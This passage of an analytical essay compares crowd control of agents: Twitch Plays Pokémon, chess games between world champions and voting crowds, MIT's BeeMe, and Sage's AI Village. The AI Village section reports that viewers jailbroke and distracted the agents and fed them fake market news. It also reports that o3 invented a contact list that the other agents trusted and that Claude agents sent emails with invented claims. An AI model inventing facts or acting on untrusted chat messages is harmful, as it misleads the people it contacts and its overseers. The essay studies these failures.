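The ledge was a good place to look for trolls because "down" was seldom useful there and did a lot of damage. Aleta and Moreno compared the most active players by the share of their commands that were "down". They found that 7% looked like trolls under a loose test, which flags anyone with an unusually high share, and 1% did under a strict test, which requires "down" to make up more than half of a player's commands.

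Both figures cover only people who sent more than 25 commands in that stretch, about 5% of the players, so they leave out anyone who typed "down" ten times and left. The logs for this part of the game record the minute but not the second of each message, so nobody can check where the character was when a given "down" arrived. Some players may also have typed "down" in good faith. Kotaku reported that players at one point steered the character into a building so that everyone could then mash "down" and come out lined up with a tree they needed to cut.

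Haque also estimated that about 1% of users were trolls, using a different method. The project collected 38 million chat messages over 73 days, a period that included later games. It described each user by ten measures, including how often their commands matched the most popular ones in the same 20 seconds and how often they pressed "start". Users far from the typical profile counted as trolls. The program correctly labelled a few test accounts that Haque had set up to behave well or badly, but Haque had no list of real trolls to check it against, and the percentage depended on where Haque set the cut-off.

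The two 1% figures describe different groups of people and use different definitions, so the match between them is weak confirmation. Haque's method has the same weakness as Legion's weights, since it treats disagreement with the crowd as a sign of bad intent. A player who allowed for the lag by typing the command the character would need in 25 seconds would often have disagreed with everyone else. A player who pressed "start" to stop the character from overshooting would have looked like a troll on two measures.

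*Crowdsourcing Controller* takes the use of agreement further by letting a player's weight become negative if they keep voting against the crowd. Each of their votes then counts against the option it names, so a troll who always picks the wrong button helps the others find the right one. But a player with a slow connection can also end up with a negative weight, and their votes would keep counting against their choices after the connection recovered. The researchers therefore limited how far a weight could fall.

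### A vote on how to vote

By the sixth day, the crowd had spent almost 24 hours stuck in a maze. Kotaku Australia reported that the programmer had earlier wanted to see players try "without any compromises". He now took the stream down for fifteen minutes and brought it back with a plurality vote. The program counted commands for ten seconds at a time, later five, and carried out only the most popular. Players could combine up to nine button presses in one command, such as "left3" for three steps to the left.

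Many players hated the new voting system and used it to protest. They sent the command "start9", which pressed the menu button nine times, opening and closing the menu while the character stood still. Within about three minutes, these messages rose from four a minute to more than 300, and the game stalled for over eight minutes. The programmer gave in and removed the vote.

The protesters didn't need a majority because they all voted for the same command, "start9". At 300 messages a minute, they cast about 25 votes in every five-second window. People who wanted to move had to agree on both a direction and a number of steps, so their votes could split between "left", "left2" and "left3". In *An investigation into how distributed creative communities engage in the creative process*, Kirwan (2024) counted 14,568 "start9" messages on the day of the protest. These made up only 1.4% of the day's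 commands, but most of their effect came from being sent together.

The protest was strategic voting rather than trolling. The protesters didn't care about opening and closing a menu, but they voted for it to make the new rule unworkable, and they succeeded in getting the old one back. Kirwan argues that the two sides understood the goal differently, with some players wanting to finish the game and others wanting to finish it under the original conditions.

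Two hours later the programmer let the crowd choose the rule as a compromise. Players could type "democracy" for the plurality vote or "anarchy" for the original free-for-all, and a meter on the screen showed the balance. The game switched to democracy when democracy's share of these votes rose above 75%, and back to anarchy when it fell below 25%. The programmer later changed the thresholds to 80% and 50%, which made democracy harder to start and much easier to end.

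Voting did not get the crowd out of the maze quickly. The escape took more than 40 hours, roughly half of them after voting was first tried. Players had to get the game switched to voting mode before they could vote on moves, and even then they were choosing moves based on delayed video.

### How a minority kept winning back control

Nearly 400,000 people voted on the mode. Aleta and Moreno found that 54% of them voted only for democracy, 28% only for anarchy and 18% for both. Yet the crowd played most of the rest of the game under anarchy.

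The thresholds explain part of this. Democracy needed 75% of the vote to win, but if every committed supporter of democracy or anarchy had voted once at the same moment, democracy would have got only about 66%.

The mode also depended on who kept voting. The total number of mode votes rose before each switch to democracy and dropped sharply afterwards, because the democrats had the mode they wanted and went back to playing. The anarchists kept voting, which pulled the meter down until the game returned to anarchy. The democrats then started voting again, and the cycle repeated.

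Suppose 400 democrats and 90 anarchists are voting. Democracy has 82% of the vote and takes effect. If 320 democrats then stop voting to focus on the maze, the remaining 80 make up 47% of the vote, and under the later thresholds anarchy returns even though nobody has changed sides. Under the earlier thresholds, anarchy would have returned only once fewer than 30 democrats were still voting.

Kirwan's daily counts fit this account. They add up to about 2.2 million votes for democracy and 2.0 million for anarchy, although people who voted only for democracy outnumbered those who voted only for anarchy by almost two to one. The average anarchy voter must therefore have voted much more often. Kirwan concludes instead that the democracy voters were more determined, but based this on the number of votes without considering the number of voters. The counts are more reliable as proportions than as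 totals, since they include only about 13 million commands and Twitch reported 122 million.

Aleta and Moreno compared each voter's consecutive votes and found that switches from anarchy to democracy always made up less than 5% of them. Switches the other way were also rare, except in bursts just after the game left democracy. These voters probably wanted careful control for a difficult stretch and anarchy for the rest of the game.

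The clearest such stretch was the Safari Zone, where the game removes the player after 500 steps. Hilliard reports that the programmer had planned to disable the limit with a cheat code, but democracy made that unnecessary. At first the democrats won control and lost it as usual, but they kept it once they learned to keep voting for democracy instead of entering game commands. After a few minutes they eased off and the meter barely moved, which suggests that the anarchists had accepted that democracy was needed there, even if hardly any of them would vote for it.

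Players repeated the "start9" protest whenever democracy took effect, and ten days after the first protest, fewer than 10% of those sending the command had taken part in the original. Aleta and Moreno explain this with social identity theory, which holds that people who feel part of a group learn its norms by watching other members. Blocking the game was rude under anarchy, but under democracy anarchists came to see it as the right thing to do.

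Players who voted only for democracy were a narrow majority of those who voted on the mode, but most players never voted on it, some because they had left before there was a mode to choose. It would therefore be too simple to say that a minority overruled the majority. The outcome depended as much on how persistently people voted as on how many supported each mode. The system also favoured anarchy by design, since the programmer had set a much higher threshold for leaving it than for returning to it.

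Democracy wasn't always the safer mode either. Trolls who make up 5% of the input get about 5% of the moves under a random draw. They usually get none under a plurality vote, but can get all of them if they coordinate while everyone else is split. According to Kirwan, the streamer Destiny planned to use this by having fans vote for democracy and then release the crowd's best Pokémon, which deletes them from the game. The plan failed. Soon afterwards, on what players called Bloody Sunday, the crowd accidentally released twelve of its Pokémon while trying to fetch one from storage.

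### Slower than one player, and more popular

According to Twitch, the crowd finished *Pokémon Red* in 16 days, 7 hours and 45 minutes. That is about 392 hours, or 15 times the 26 hours an average player needs. Aleta and Moreno write that the crowd took only ten times longer, but their own figure of 17 days is also nearer to fifteen times.

They also argue that the crowd progressed remarkably fast except where it got stuck, but most of the delay came from the rest of the game. The ledge and the maze together took about 55 hours. The rest still took some 337 hours, 13 times as long as one player needs for the whole game.

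The crowd was slower than an ordinary single player, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from sharing the controls, because a single player also sees the result of each button press immediately. A fairer baseline would be one person playing with the crowd's 25-second delay, which nobody seems to have measured. The crowd also had some help from the programmer. When it once reset the game by pressing four buttons together, the programmer happened to be watching, loaded a recent save and disabled one of the buttons.

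Most people did not come to see the game finished quickly. Viewers watched for more than a billion minutes in total, enough time for over 600,000 ordinary playthroughs. Chen's model suggested that anarchy was a poor way to finish a game, but Chen still called it fun to watch.

Aleta and Moreno suggest that the failures may have been part of the attraction. They measured frustration by counting the extra letters people typed in "no", and the average rose on Bloody Sunday and stayed higher for the rest of the event. People still kept playing, and some popular games are deliberately infuriating. The suggestion is plausible, but the logs show only that frustration and enthusiasm coexisted. The number of new players fell after the first week, and nobody asked those who left why they did.

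They also think anarchy appealed to players because people enjoy seeing a game respond to them, even when they have little control over what it does. Under anarchy the character was always doing something, and any player could imagine having caused it. Democracy gave players more control over where the character went, but it moved only once every five seconds. A designer could reasonably choose different rules depending on whether the goal is to finish the game or to keep the audience.

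Larger crowds make it harder to give each person that feeling. In *VIBES*, Yin and Xiao (2025) let viewers act directly on the picture of a livestreamed game. They still list lag and the shrinking influence of each viewer among the main problems of audience-controlled games. *Crowdsourcing Controller* offers a partial answer for small groups. Its players jointly steer a black dinosaur over obstacles, and each also has a coloured dinosaur that only they control. When the black one crashes, players can see whether their own jump would have cleared the obstacle. Legion's workers lacked this feedback when the robot did not follow their input.

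## World champions against voting crowds: chess in 1999 and 2025

The crowd that played *Pokémon Red* pressed a button every second or so while watching delayed video. Crowds that play chess have had about a day for each move, and everyone sees the current position. But their mistakes are harder to repair. A side that gives away its queen, the strongest piece, has normally lost, while a *Pokémon* character that falls off a ledge can walk back around.

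In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began a game against anyone who wanted to vote on Microsoft's gaming website. Microsoft's *Kasparov to Play Internet Chess Tournament on MSN* (1999) invited people of every skill level. The organisers had reason to fear a one-sided game, because another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996. So they gave the new crowd coaches, a place to talk and plenty of time.

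Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but the game was close. More than 58,000 people voted at least once, according to Microsoft (1999). Kasparov admitted in September that the game was harder than expected, according to Microsoft's *Garry Kasparov Calls MSN World Challenge "One for the History Books"* (1999).

### Eighteen hours to vote

Krush and Regan (1999) explain in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that the site published Kasparov's latest move and the coaches' advice every other day at 3 p.m. New York time. People could then vote until 9 the next morning, which gave them 18 hours rather than the 24 that Microsoft had advertised. The site announced the result six hours later. Voters could choose any legal move, and the move with a plurality of the votes won.

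The four coaches were teenagers: Étienne Bacrot, 16, a French grandmaster (the highest title in chess); Florin Felecan, 19, from the United States; Irina Krush, 15, the US women's champion; and Elisabeth Pähtz, 14, from Germany. Each recommended a move and explained it. A moderator, grandmaster Danny King, wrote commentary but wasn't supposed to recommend moves.

*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that about 5,000 people voted on each move. Microsoft's own figure, reported in Salon's *Microsoft chess*, was 6,000 to 10,000. Between 90 and 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people emerged as regular, respected analysts, or about one for every 3,000 to 6,000 people who voted at any point in the game.

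The coaches' main effect was to concentrate the vote on a few reasonable moves. Suppose half of 5,000 voters ignore all advice and pick at random among 30 legal moves, while the other half split evenly between two coaches' suggestions. Each random move gets about 83 votes, and each recommended move gets over 1,300. The random voters outnumber the supporters of either recommendation, but their votes are split among too many moves for any other move to win.

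This protection disappears when weak players all like the same bad move. On move 46, 9% of the voters wanted to advance a pawn to the far side of the board and turn it into a queen at once, against the coaches' advice. Kasparov would have captured the new queen and gone on to win. On the next move, 15% voted to save a knight, which would also have lost the game. The jury theorem requires voters' errors to be independent, but on each move these voters fell for the same temptation.

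The filter also depends on the quality of the coaches' advice. Marko and Haworth credit the coaches with the fact that no two of them recommended the same losing move early in the game. The crowd still has a choice when the four coaches disagree, but a bad move can get a large bloc of votes if two of them recommend it.

### How Krush connected the analysts to the voters

Krush's influence began with move 10. While looking at positions on an old pocket chess set, she had found a new move that brought the queen forward to attack two of Kasparov's pawns at once. She tested it with trainers, introduced it on the bulletin board and emailed Pähtz to say that she would propose it. The move narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

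Microsoft then asked the coaches not to coordinate with each other. Marko and Haworth list the coaches' excessive independence among the event's faults. A coach who didn't talk to the others or read the bulletin board could recommend a move that somebody had already shown to be losing. Coordination also has a risk, since coaches who talk may copy each other's mistakes.

Krush did read it, and she kept a public record of possible moves, the best replies to them and the replies to those, updating it as people found improvements. The record spared the analysts from repeating each other's work and gave voters a reason to trust the recommendation. Stronger players began to send her ideas too, including Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won a world title while the game was going on.

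According to *Chess Dispute*, an account by Bean, an Australian participant, the crowd followed Krush on 53 of the first 57 moves, even when the other three coaches opposed her. On move 18 the other three all recommended the same move, but Krush's won by 43% to 35%. On move 26 all three opposed her again, and her move won by 42.61% to 42.14%, a margin of about 24 votes if 5,000 people took part.

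Trolls caused more trouble on the bulletin board than in most of the votes. Krush put up with abuse there and at one point left, until another member's petition brought her back. Without voting, a few hostile people nearly cut the link between the analysts and the thousands of voters who never visited the board.

### How the game fell apart

By move 50 each side had turned a pawn into a new queen. Kasparov had one other pawn, three steps from becoming another queen, and the World had two pawns with further to go. The World's best hope was a draw. Its queen had to keep giving check, or attacking Kasparov's king, so that he had to respond instead of advancing his pawn.

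No computer in 1999 could solve this position, but complete tables of seven-piece endings have since solved it. The last column below gives the result if both sides had played perfectly after the World's move.

| Move | What the main analysts wanted | What won the vote | Result with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | King into the corner | A pawn advance, by 39% to 34% | Draw |
| 52 | King to a square clear of its own pawn | King in front of its own pawn, with 42% | Draw |
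| 54 | Sacrifice of a pawn to free the queen | The same move | Loss |
| 58 | The more stubborn of two queen moves | The other queen move, by 49% to 44% | Loss |
| 59 | Queen giveaway, in protest | The same move, with 66%, annulled | Loss |

At move 51, Krush and most of the serious analysts wanted to move the king into the corner. This would have left a pawn open to capture, but they had worked out that losing it wouldn't matter. Pähtz suggested moving the pawn out of danger, and that move won the vote. It was the first time in more than 40 moves that the crowd had rejected Krush's advice. A bulletin board member calling himself Jose Unodos then claimed to have rigged the vote by entering many email addresses. Microsoft replied that this was impossible.

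At move 52 the World's king was in check and had to move. The bulletin board eventually agreed on one square, which Krush recommended, but two other coaches preferred another, and the moderator, King, gave them some support. The two coaches' move narrowly won the vote. It let Kasparov check again and improve his queen's position without losing time.

At move 53, Martin Sims, another member of the board, tested Microsoft's assurance by voting about 250 times for a move that gave the queen away for nothing. Sims chose it because nobody sensible would vote for it. The move received about 5% of the vote and appeared among the top five.

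At move 58 the coaching system broke down. Kasparov's move reached Krush late, after she had gone to bed, and she had school tests the next day. She had never been late before, according to *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*. Her sponsor warned Microsoft of the delay, and the voting page carried a notice throughout that her recommendation would "appear here shortly", but it never appeared. Bean cites emails showing that Krush sent it at 12:20 p.m. Pacific time. Microsoft said the recommendation had arrived after 4 p.m., when the company generally had no staff to update the site.

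Voters therefore saw two coaches, Bacrot and Pähtz, recommending a queen move that people on the bulletin board already knew would lose. Only Felecan recommended the better move. King called the losing move a "sensible option", and voters chose it.

There was no button for resigning, so at move 59 the furious analysts campaigned to give away the queen instead. The move won 66.27% of the vote, but Microsoft deleted every vote for it, citing ballot stuffing, and played the runner-up. Microsoft then added an option to resign, which got 28% of the vote at first and 51% after move 62, ending the game.

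The protest resembled the "start9" campaign in Twitch Plays Pokémon, but the chess protesters achieved nothing because Microsoft could remove their votes before the move took effect.

### What the ballot stuffing proved

Sims proved that one person could cast hundreds of votes. If 250 votes made up 5% of the total, about 5,000 votes were cast. The gap at move 51 was also about five percentage points, so one person casting as many votes as Sims could have decided that vote.

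It is unclear whether anyone cheated. Unodos offered a claim rather than a controlled test, and Bean says that Sims used a different method, registering many accounts from one internet address. The result could also have been honest, since a coach backed the move that won the vote, and it saved a pawn that looked to be in danger, which appeals to ordinary players. Krush had serious doubts about the vote, but she based them on cheating being possible and the result being surprising.

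The evidence of vote stuffing is better for move 59. Marko and Haworth, who sympathised with the protesters, write that the team "multiple-voted" for the giveaway. Microsoft later said this was the only move on which stuffing had reached a significant level. But it didn't explain how it had detected the false votes, or why it threw out the honest votes along with them. Bean points out that many members had voted for the move exactly once. Nobody outside Microsoft can say whether the move would have won if only honest votes had been counted.

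Small-scale cheating would have been nearly impossible to notice. Sims was easy to spot only because he wanted to be. Two of Krush's recommendations, at moves 26 and 36, won by less than 0.6 percentage points, or fewer than 60 votes even in a turnout of 10,000. Sixty extra votes for a plausible move would have looked like a close result. The cheat could also have been on Kasparov's side, since nothing stopped his supporters from voting for the World's second-best move.

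Repeated voting was hard to prevent. Microsoft went back to admitting only Windows users, but one Windows user could still open many accounts. Some readers of Bean's article suggested allowing one vote per internet address, but another said that 300 chemists, many of them chess players, shared an address at work. Public rankings of AI models now face the same problem.

### The expert's mistake

The computer tables don't support the participants' view that the stuffed ballots and the late email caused the loss. The World could still draw after the disputed votes at moves 51 and 52, and by move 58 it was lost whichever queen move it chose. The better move would only have made the win much harder for Kasparov. His published proof that he was winning anyway contained an error, so he might not have found the win.

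The pawn sacrifice at move 54, which Krush had recommended, turned a draw into a loss. Bacrot suggested a queen move that would have held the draw.

Her mistake can be traced back to the vote at move 52, because the sacrifice came from the analysis of the plan that the crowd had rejected then. It would have worked with the king on the square Krush had wanted, but by then the king was in the corner, and the sacrifice lost. Legion's robot had a similar problem when close votes mixed pieces of two plans, although here the crowd had chosen one plan and its best adviser borrowed a move from the other.

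The better move would probably have won the vote at move 58 if Microsoft had posted Krush's advice, since it needed only about five more points and already had Felecan's support. Bean is certain it would have won, but the crowd had overruled Krush on two of the previous seven moves even when her advice was posted.

### Whether the crowd was better than its best member

Bean concludes that the bulletin board, led by Krush and helped by computers, could produce moves as good as Kasparov's. But Datta argues in *Chess #636* that a plurality is more likely to be wrong than one strong player, especially in a complicated ending, even if every voter has a strong chess program.

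The two claims are compatible because Bean is talking mainly about analysis and Datta about voting. Discussion plainly helped, since one person could notice a good move, another find the flaw in it and a third repair it, without needing a majority. Voters then mostly approved the move Krush had chosen from this analysis. They overruled her four times up to move 57, with little sign that their moves were better.

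The result against Kasparov can't show how much voting weakened the crowd's play. A game between Krush and Kasparov with the same analysts and the same two-day cycle, but no vote, would show this, but nobody has played one.

Kasparov wasn't quite playing alone either. He consulted two other strong players and a chess program, and he admitted afterwards that he had read the World's bulletin board during the game. The crowd was therefore revealing its plans to one of the best players ever. It could have hidden the discussion, but then most voters would have seen even less of the analysis.

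### Carlsen's draw with 143,000 players

In 2025 the crowd finally held Magnus Carlsen, the world number one and a five-time world champion, to a draw. They played on Chess.com for six weeks, and the game ended after 32 moves. According to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, participants cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move. The average participant voted on only three or four moves.

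The World drew by repeating the same position three times, which allows a player to claim a draw. Five coaches advised the crowd, and members posted more than 30,000 comments in the forum. The game used a variant called Freestyle, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Carlsen therefore couldn't rely on his years of opening preparation, nor could the crowd look up what grandmasters usually play.

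The World nearly blundered on move 5, when 35% voted for a bishop move that would have let Carlsen win a piece for nothing, normally a decisive advantage at this level. A sound exchange of knights beat it by 700 votes, so the bishop move would have won if 351 people had switched to it.

Nearly two-thirds of the voters chose a move other than the blunder, but they split their votes among several alternatives. A runoff between the top two moves would have been safer and would have given everyone a second chance to notice the danger.

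Even rare accidents of this kind add up in chess. A crowd that chose a losing move in one vote out of 50 would get through 32 moves without choosing one only about 52% of the time, and through 62 moves, the length of the Kasparov game, about 29% of the time. To get through the longer game nine times out of ten, it would have to choose a losing move less than once in 500 votes. A crowd of amateurs needs very good advice or discussion to be that reliable.

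The discussion seems to have improved as the game went on. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, said the team became more organised and began to look for moves that might lose the game before they could win a vote. It also looked ahead to Carlsen's likely replies. Carlsen thought he had a slightly better position early on, but said "they didn't give me a single chance" after that.

### What a draw is worth

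Carlsen described the World's play as "very, very sound chess", though not enterprising. That style suits a voting crowd, because to draw, the World mostly had to avoid mistakes and exchange pieces when it could. Winning would have required voters to stick to a plan for many moves, even if different people voted each day.

The slow pace helped too. Much of a champion's advantage in an ordinary game comes from calculating quickly and accurately without moving the pieces. With a day for each move, amateurs can set up a board, try out ideas and ask the coaches what they have missed. A draw under these conditions is weak evidence of how the same crowd would do with five minutes a move.

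Computer help is the biggest uncertainty. In 1999 a "Computer Chess Team" openly ran programs for the World, although they were of little use in the final ending. By 2025 a free program on a phone could beat any human. Chess.com's ordinary rules forbid players to use such programs during a game, but no website can monitor what 143,000 people do before they vote. A few cheats could also have influenced many honest voters by posting a program's move in the forum as their own idea.

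The game gives some evidence against widespread cheating. Any modern program would have immediately rejected the bishop move at move 5, so at least a third of the voters weren't following one then. The team's reaction to its pawn advance on move 12 also suggests that it hadn't secretly checked the move. Mattson said the team felt "demoralized" after playing it, and a team that knew the move was good would have had no reason to be. The advance might otherwise look like a computer's choice, because it pleased Carlsen at first and he only later saw that it was good. Neither point rules out computer help later in the game.

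One game against each champion is too few to separate the effects of crowd size, coaching, the opponent and luck. Unlike Kasparov's opponents, the crowd that lost easily to Karpov in 1996 had no panel of coaches. This fits the idea that advice matters, but that crowd also faced a different champion in a different event. In 2024 Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, beat a crowd of about 70,000 on Chess.com. Carlsen's crowd was twice as large and got a better result, but nothing in the two games suggests that size was the reason.

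Carlsen had also drawn with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11, in a 31-move game hosted by the Norwegian online newspaper Nettavisen. He was a far stronger player by 2025 but got the same result, so a single draw is a poor measure of how well a crowd plays.

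## Crowds giving orders in a chat: BeeMe and the AI Village

The players of *Pokémon Red* had seven buttons, and a chess crowd can choose only among legal moves. Votes are harder to count when people can ask for anything in their own words, because "Turn left", "go left" and "the other door!!" may all mean the same thing. Someone has to read the messages and decide what the crowd wants, and that person can end up with more control over the agent than the crowd has.

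BeeMe, an online game staged on Halloween night in 2018, used human go-betweens for this job. According to the announcement of MIT Media Lab's *BeeMe*, an actor would "give up their free will and let Internet users control their every action". Players had to help the actor defeat Zookd, an evil AI that had accidentally got loose online.

### Orders through an earpiece

In *BeeMe* (Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan, 2020), two crowds each directed their own actor around the MIT campus. The website assigned players to one of the crowds at random without telling them. The actors streamed video of their surroundings and did only what a go-between in a control room told them through an earpiece. The go-betweens had instructions to pass on only commands that the crowd had agreed on.

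The BBC's *MIT invites you to control a human on Halloween* had said the public would vote on each action. The site let players propose commands, vote them up or down and watch a running tally. But the chat was faster, so people typed their orders there, and the go-betweens had to read the chat and judge what the crowd wanted.

The event lasted about an hour. The researchers counted 1,935 logins in the hours around it, but only 683 people wrote in the chat, sending 6,102 messages. One actor received 91 commands and the other 84, so each got a new command about every 40 seconds. There were roughly 35 chat messages for every command.

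The ten missions involved moving things, finding places, talking to people and coordinating with the other actor. The last was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. Both crowds chose to cooperate. The go-betweens thought the crowds handled movement and navigation better than conversation. The lag probably made conversation harder, because people usually won't wait for a crowd to catch up.

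### What the go-betweens passed on

Only 36% of the commands in one crowd and 22% in the other, about 50 of 175 in total, were among that crowd's most frequent suggestions. *Real-time Internet Control of Situated Human Agents*, an earlier draft of the same study, presents these figures under a heading about how frequent suggestions "were often the winners". The published version changed the heading to "Frequent Suggestions Did Not Always Win", which still understates how often the go-betweens passed over those suggestions.

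The players noticed, and while one actor was making tea, one player complained that "nobody said to make tea" and another that it was "a super old command". Others decided that the show was scripted. Players were much more patient when an order had even a small basis in the chat.

Some of this was a problem of timing. If "make tea" and "leave the room" were about equally popular, a go-between might order the tea first and then tell the actor to leave, ignoring whatever people had typed in the meantime. The newest messages weren't a reliable guide either, because people were often still talking about the previous order for roughly the first 40% of the time before the next one.

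Pescetelli and colleagues offer two explanations for the orders that few players supported. The go-betweens may have had too much to read, or they may have been steering on purpose, to move the story along or help an actor who was stuck. A third possibility is that they sometimes picked out the one player who had solved the puzzle. In the Kasparov game, a good idea from one analyst still needed thousands of votes, whereas a go-between could adopt one player's idea at once. But picking out single players wasn't what the go-betweens had been told to do, and the players couldn't tell which of these was happening.

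### Undress, say "yeet", shout "viva la Peru!"

The researchers describe several kinds of unusual player. The "obscene" player asks for something indecent, such as "undress". The "saboteur" demands something irrelevant, such as "say 'yeet'", and repeats it or types it in capitals to force it through. The "joker" also makes odd requests, such as "shout 'viva la Peru!'", but doesn't insist. The researchers also list "emotional" players, who type things like "screammmmm". Such messages are harder for a program to count, but they aren't trolling. The study doesn't give the number of players of each kind.

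BeeMe's go-betweens could override the crowd, and this discretion also protected the actors, because a go-between can ignore an order such as "undress". It would be hard to take that power away from the go-betweens and still protect the actors. The Tele-Actor's audience voted on its orders directly, and within minutes it was asking the Tele-Actor to bark.

### Replacing the go-between with a tally

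Pescetelli and colleagues tried six simple algorithms as replacements for the go-between. The researchers reduced each message to a verb and a noun, such as "make tea", ranked the pairs by how often or how recently people had typed them, and compared the ranking with the command the go-between gave. They developed the algorithms on one crowd's messages and tested them on the other's.

The simplest algorithm's top pair matched the order exactly 5.5% of the time. The best algorithm gave extra weight to recent messages and matched 31% of orders, compared with about 2% for chance. When the researchers removed "arbitrary" orders, which had appeared in the chat at most once, the best score rose to 84%.

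The 84% comes from a lenient test. An order counted as matched if at least half of its words appeared among the algorithm's top five pairs. "Turn" therefore matched "turn left", and "turn right" presumably would have too. An algorithm directing a real actor would have to choose a single order.

Removing the arbitrary orders also left very few to match. The exact-match score rose from 5.5% to 21%, and since removing orders can't create new matches, about three-quarters of that crowd's orders must have been removed. The 84% figure covers only the remaining quarter, in which the go-between was already following the chat.

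A perfect score would be no better, because it would mean the system had copied the go-between, including their bias. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest judging future systems by results, such as player satisfaction.

They also built a version that works live. It keeps a running score for every verb–noun pair:

score = Σ 1000 / √(age of message + 5000), summed over all messages containing that pair

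A new message adds about 14 points, and one that is 15,000 of the program's time units old adds about 7. Old suggestions lose weight gradually, so the program needs no fixed voting window. But the formula counts messages rather than people. A saboteur who types "say yeet" ten times gets almost ten times the influence of someone who asks once, while a human reader would see one person repeating a request. Counting only each player's latest message, as Legion did with key presses, would fix most of this problem.

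### Why ten completed missions prove little

Both crowds completed all ten missions despite the trolls and the lag. This is weak evidence that the crowds controlled the actors, since most orders didn't reflect what the crowds were mainly asking for. The go-betweens worked with the researchers, announced the missions to the players and may have nudged the actors towards the solutions. The actors could also do everyday tasks, such as making tea, without detailed instructions.

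The researchers also didn't test one player directing an actor alone, or a go-between running the game with the chat switched off. If a go-between could have finished the missions without reading a single message, we learn nothing about the crowd from the fact that they were finished. Assigning players at random doesn't help, because both crowds played under the same conditions, so the researchers got a second run of the game but no comparison. A better test would use go-betweens who don't know the solution and so can't steer towards it.

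### AI agents that read the chat themselves

Sage, a charity, started the AI Village in April 2025 with four AI models, each with its own computer and internet access. The models pursue a shared goal and talk in a group chat while the public watches. For the first few months, any viewer could write in that chat too, with no go-between. The Village had several agents rather than one, but each had the same task as BeeMe's go-betweens. Each model read the messages and acted on some of them, without a vote count or any other set rule for combining them.

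The agents' first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised almost $2,000. They also did a lot of favours for viewers. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that viewers got them to play Wordle, plan a four-day trip to Warsaw and attempt an OnlyFans page, and that Sage had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, an AI-written log on Sage's website, also lists a video game built for one viewer and maths exercises in Spanish for another's daughter.

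In the AI Village, a single chat message, such as a request for Wordle, could occupy an agent for a whole session, whereas a lone request would have lost a plurality vote. In *The AI Village*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, project founder Adam Binksmith pointed out that developers had refined these models for conversations with one user. An assistant that treats every message as coming from its user is easy to distract in a public chat.

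The agents' next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* calls humans "both a blessing and a curse" for the agents. One viewer offered to phone a library for them, then noticed that the agents could book the room online. Others coached them through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. But some viewers promoted a "Liberation protocol", asked for emails about budgies and encouraged the agents to look at pictures of cats.

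The agents also ignored good advice. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days looking for it, even though several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. By then the list was in every agent's memory. They had all got the claim from o3, much like voters who copy one opinion leader, so their agreement only looked like confirmation.

### Squirrels, bears and goldfish

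When the agents competed to sell merchandise, viewers flooded the chat with fake market news, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, another AI-written log that may contain errors. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that goldfish were up 9,872%, and that the Japanese president was subsidising bears. Google's Gemini switched its designs to squirrels and then to bears, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a "squirrel squad" shirt.

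BeeMe's saboteurs gave silly orders, which a go-between could reject. These trolls lied about the market instead of giving orders, so that an agent trying to make money would choose squirrels on its own. A filter for inappropriate requests would have let all their messages through.

A viewer in the same chat also helped Claude Opus 4, which had spent more than 75 minutes trying to open its store, by working out that the name it had chosen was too long. Another viewer persuaded it to talk like a "dark overlord", which it did for days until an organiser asked it to stop.

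### Deciding whom to trust

Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that some viewers had been trying to distract the agents or jailbreak them (talk them out of their rules), so Opus at one point kept a running log in its memory of which viewers were helpful and which it shouldn't trust. The models were rarely dismissive of anyone in the chat, so viewers Opus distrusted might never have known it.

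The log resembles Legion's weights, but Legion lowered a worker's weight for disagreeing with the crowd. With a log of who has been helpful, the model can credit a lone viewer who is right. This is an improvement if the model judges helpfulness well, but nobody seems to have checked whether it did. A troll could also earn a good entry by solving a few CAPTCHAs and then start disrupting the agent.

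The chat didn't label Sage's own staff either, though the agents remembered who could fix things for them. After the agents had spent weeks failing to find a venue, the organisers told them to pick a park. They quickly chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and 23 people came. This is the Village's closest example of a single operator outdoing the crowd, but it is one anecdote, and the organisers had more authority than any viewer.

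Binksmith's impression was that the people who stayed and wrote most of the messages were usually helpful. Sage hasn't published a count of how often the agents followed viewers' suggestions or how often doing so helped them. It has opened the transcripts to researchers, so someone could now study the Village as Pescetelli and colleagues studied BeeMe.

### Why Sage closed the chat

The early agents were so bad at using computers that they needed human help, according to Binksmith in *How the AI Village works*. Once newer models could manage alone, Sage closed the chat, less because of trolling than to see what they would do without help and to be confident that their strategies were their own. Binksmith says the chat was open from April to August 2025, but Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says it closed midway through the merchandise contest, which ended in July.

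With the chat closed, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment, and one of them gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. They also misbehaved without encouragement from viewers. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist. The tasks and the models had both changed, so these results can't show how much the viewers had helped or hindered.

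Sage repeated the fundraiser in 2026, which gives a closer comparison. The newer agents were far more capable but raised only $510. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the lower total mainly to a less excited audience, since viewers had been the main donors the year before. Viewers could no longer join in, the novelty of an AI fundraiser had worn off, and the agents promoted it mostly to other AIs. The crowd may therefore have helped more by donating than by giving advice, and being able to interfere may have been part of why people gave.

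Outsiders can still email the agents, but the agents often don't read their mail. Sage has most of the remaining human control. Its staff set the goals, send perhaps one to four steering messages a week and decide whether an agent may contact a stranger.

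## Agents that learn from a crowd's rewards: Cobot and Twitch Plays Robotics

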